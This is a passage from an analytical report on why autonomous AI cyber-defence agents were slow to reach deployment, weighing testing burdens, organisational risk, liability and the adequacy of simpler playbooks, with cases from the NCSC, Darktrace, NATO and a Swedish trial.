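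Even with a threshold, the number of trials is a problem. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction e of incidents. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that e is below 1%, testers need enough flawless trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

This takes about 25 days of continuous testing if each trial lasts two hours, as the Swedish attacks did. Even one serious mistake means running more trials, and testing has to start again with each new version of the model. The result also applies only to incidents like those in the test. Automatic attack disruption avoids most of this difficulty because it repeats the same few actions so often.

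Yet customers have adopted Darktrace's autonomous response even though the company does not publish how many of its responses were correct. Buyers evidently accept a system without formal assurance when its mistakes are small and easy to undo. Lack of assurance therefore explains much better why agents that would wipe machines or rewrite firewall rules did not become working systems than why agents with milder actions did not.

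### Risk, liability and agreement

In the NCSC's September 2026 article, *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argued that the obstacles to better defence are largely inside the organisation, in its budgets, patching times and approvals. Heaton concludes that buying an AI product does not get a change request approved. A director could approve a patching window or replace an obsolete server in an afternoon.

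Chismon also explained why managers hesitate. To some board members, a defensive mistake that takes down the company's systems would look much like an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone", as Martin reported. The board could hold someone inside the company responsible for the mistake.

The article lists five factors for judging the risk of automating a task: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one employee's laptop is low-risk on all five. A new rule on the main firewall affects the whole company, may stop its business and can have unforeseen effects, although staff can usually remove it. Chismon recommended starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. His own agency is building a system for autonomous defence, but he said that making autonomous defensive actions safe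 enough to deploy was an unsolved problem, and that the NCSC would publish a research agenda on it as part of Cyber Shield.

Theori's experience after the AI Cyber Challenge supports the argument that organisational reluctance matters once there is a system to install. Its system worked well enough to come third, but some operators of critical infrastructure could not get permission to use it. Reluctance does not explain why the NATO group failed to produce a working agent, because its members accepted that AICA might break friendly computers.

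There is less evidence about liability, and no project in the table of cases is known to have stopped because of it. CSET found that similar legal questions already arise with human security teams and existing products, and saw no need for immediate regulation. Liability probably has an indirect effect, by making managers less willing to approve an agent whose error rate they do not know. Better testing would reduce that reluctance, but the disputes over budgets and patching times would remain.

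### Whether simpler tools were enough

An organisation that can stop most attacks without an agent has little reason to wait for one. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that fast, self-spreading attacks are nothing new. WannaCry, ransomware that appeared in 2017, spread within and between networks without human direction or a language model and reached between 3 and 16 million computers. Stopping it did not require a defence agent. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and a kill switch in the malware's code limited the number of computers it encrypted to a few hundred thousand.

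The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 fit the same explanation, since the NCSC found that they used only familiar weaknesses. For attacks that get in, a playbook can isolate a machine in seconds. CSET added that some situations do not call for machine speed, because copying large files takes time and an automated attacker may go slowly to avoid detection. A defender can sometimes slow down the network, or switch it to manual control, until people catch up.

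The Swedish test shows the limits of this argument. Its fixed rule, which responded to every alert, did more harm than the better of the two trained agents. A real playbook would usually be more selective, but the result shows that a simple response can work badly when alerts are unreliable. The people in the test did better than both the rule and that agent, which suggests that on a staffed network the real alternative to an agent is often a playbook combined with an analyst. NATO's isolated vehicle has no analyst to work out how to restore an infected radio after a playbook cuts it off, and the playbook cannot do this itself.
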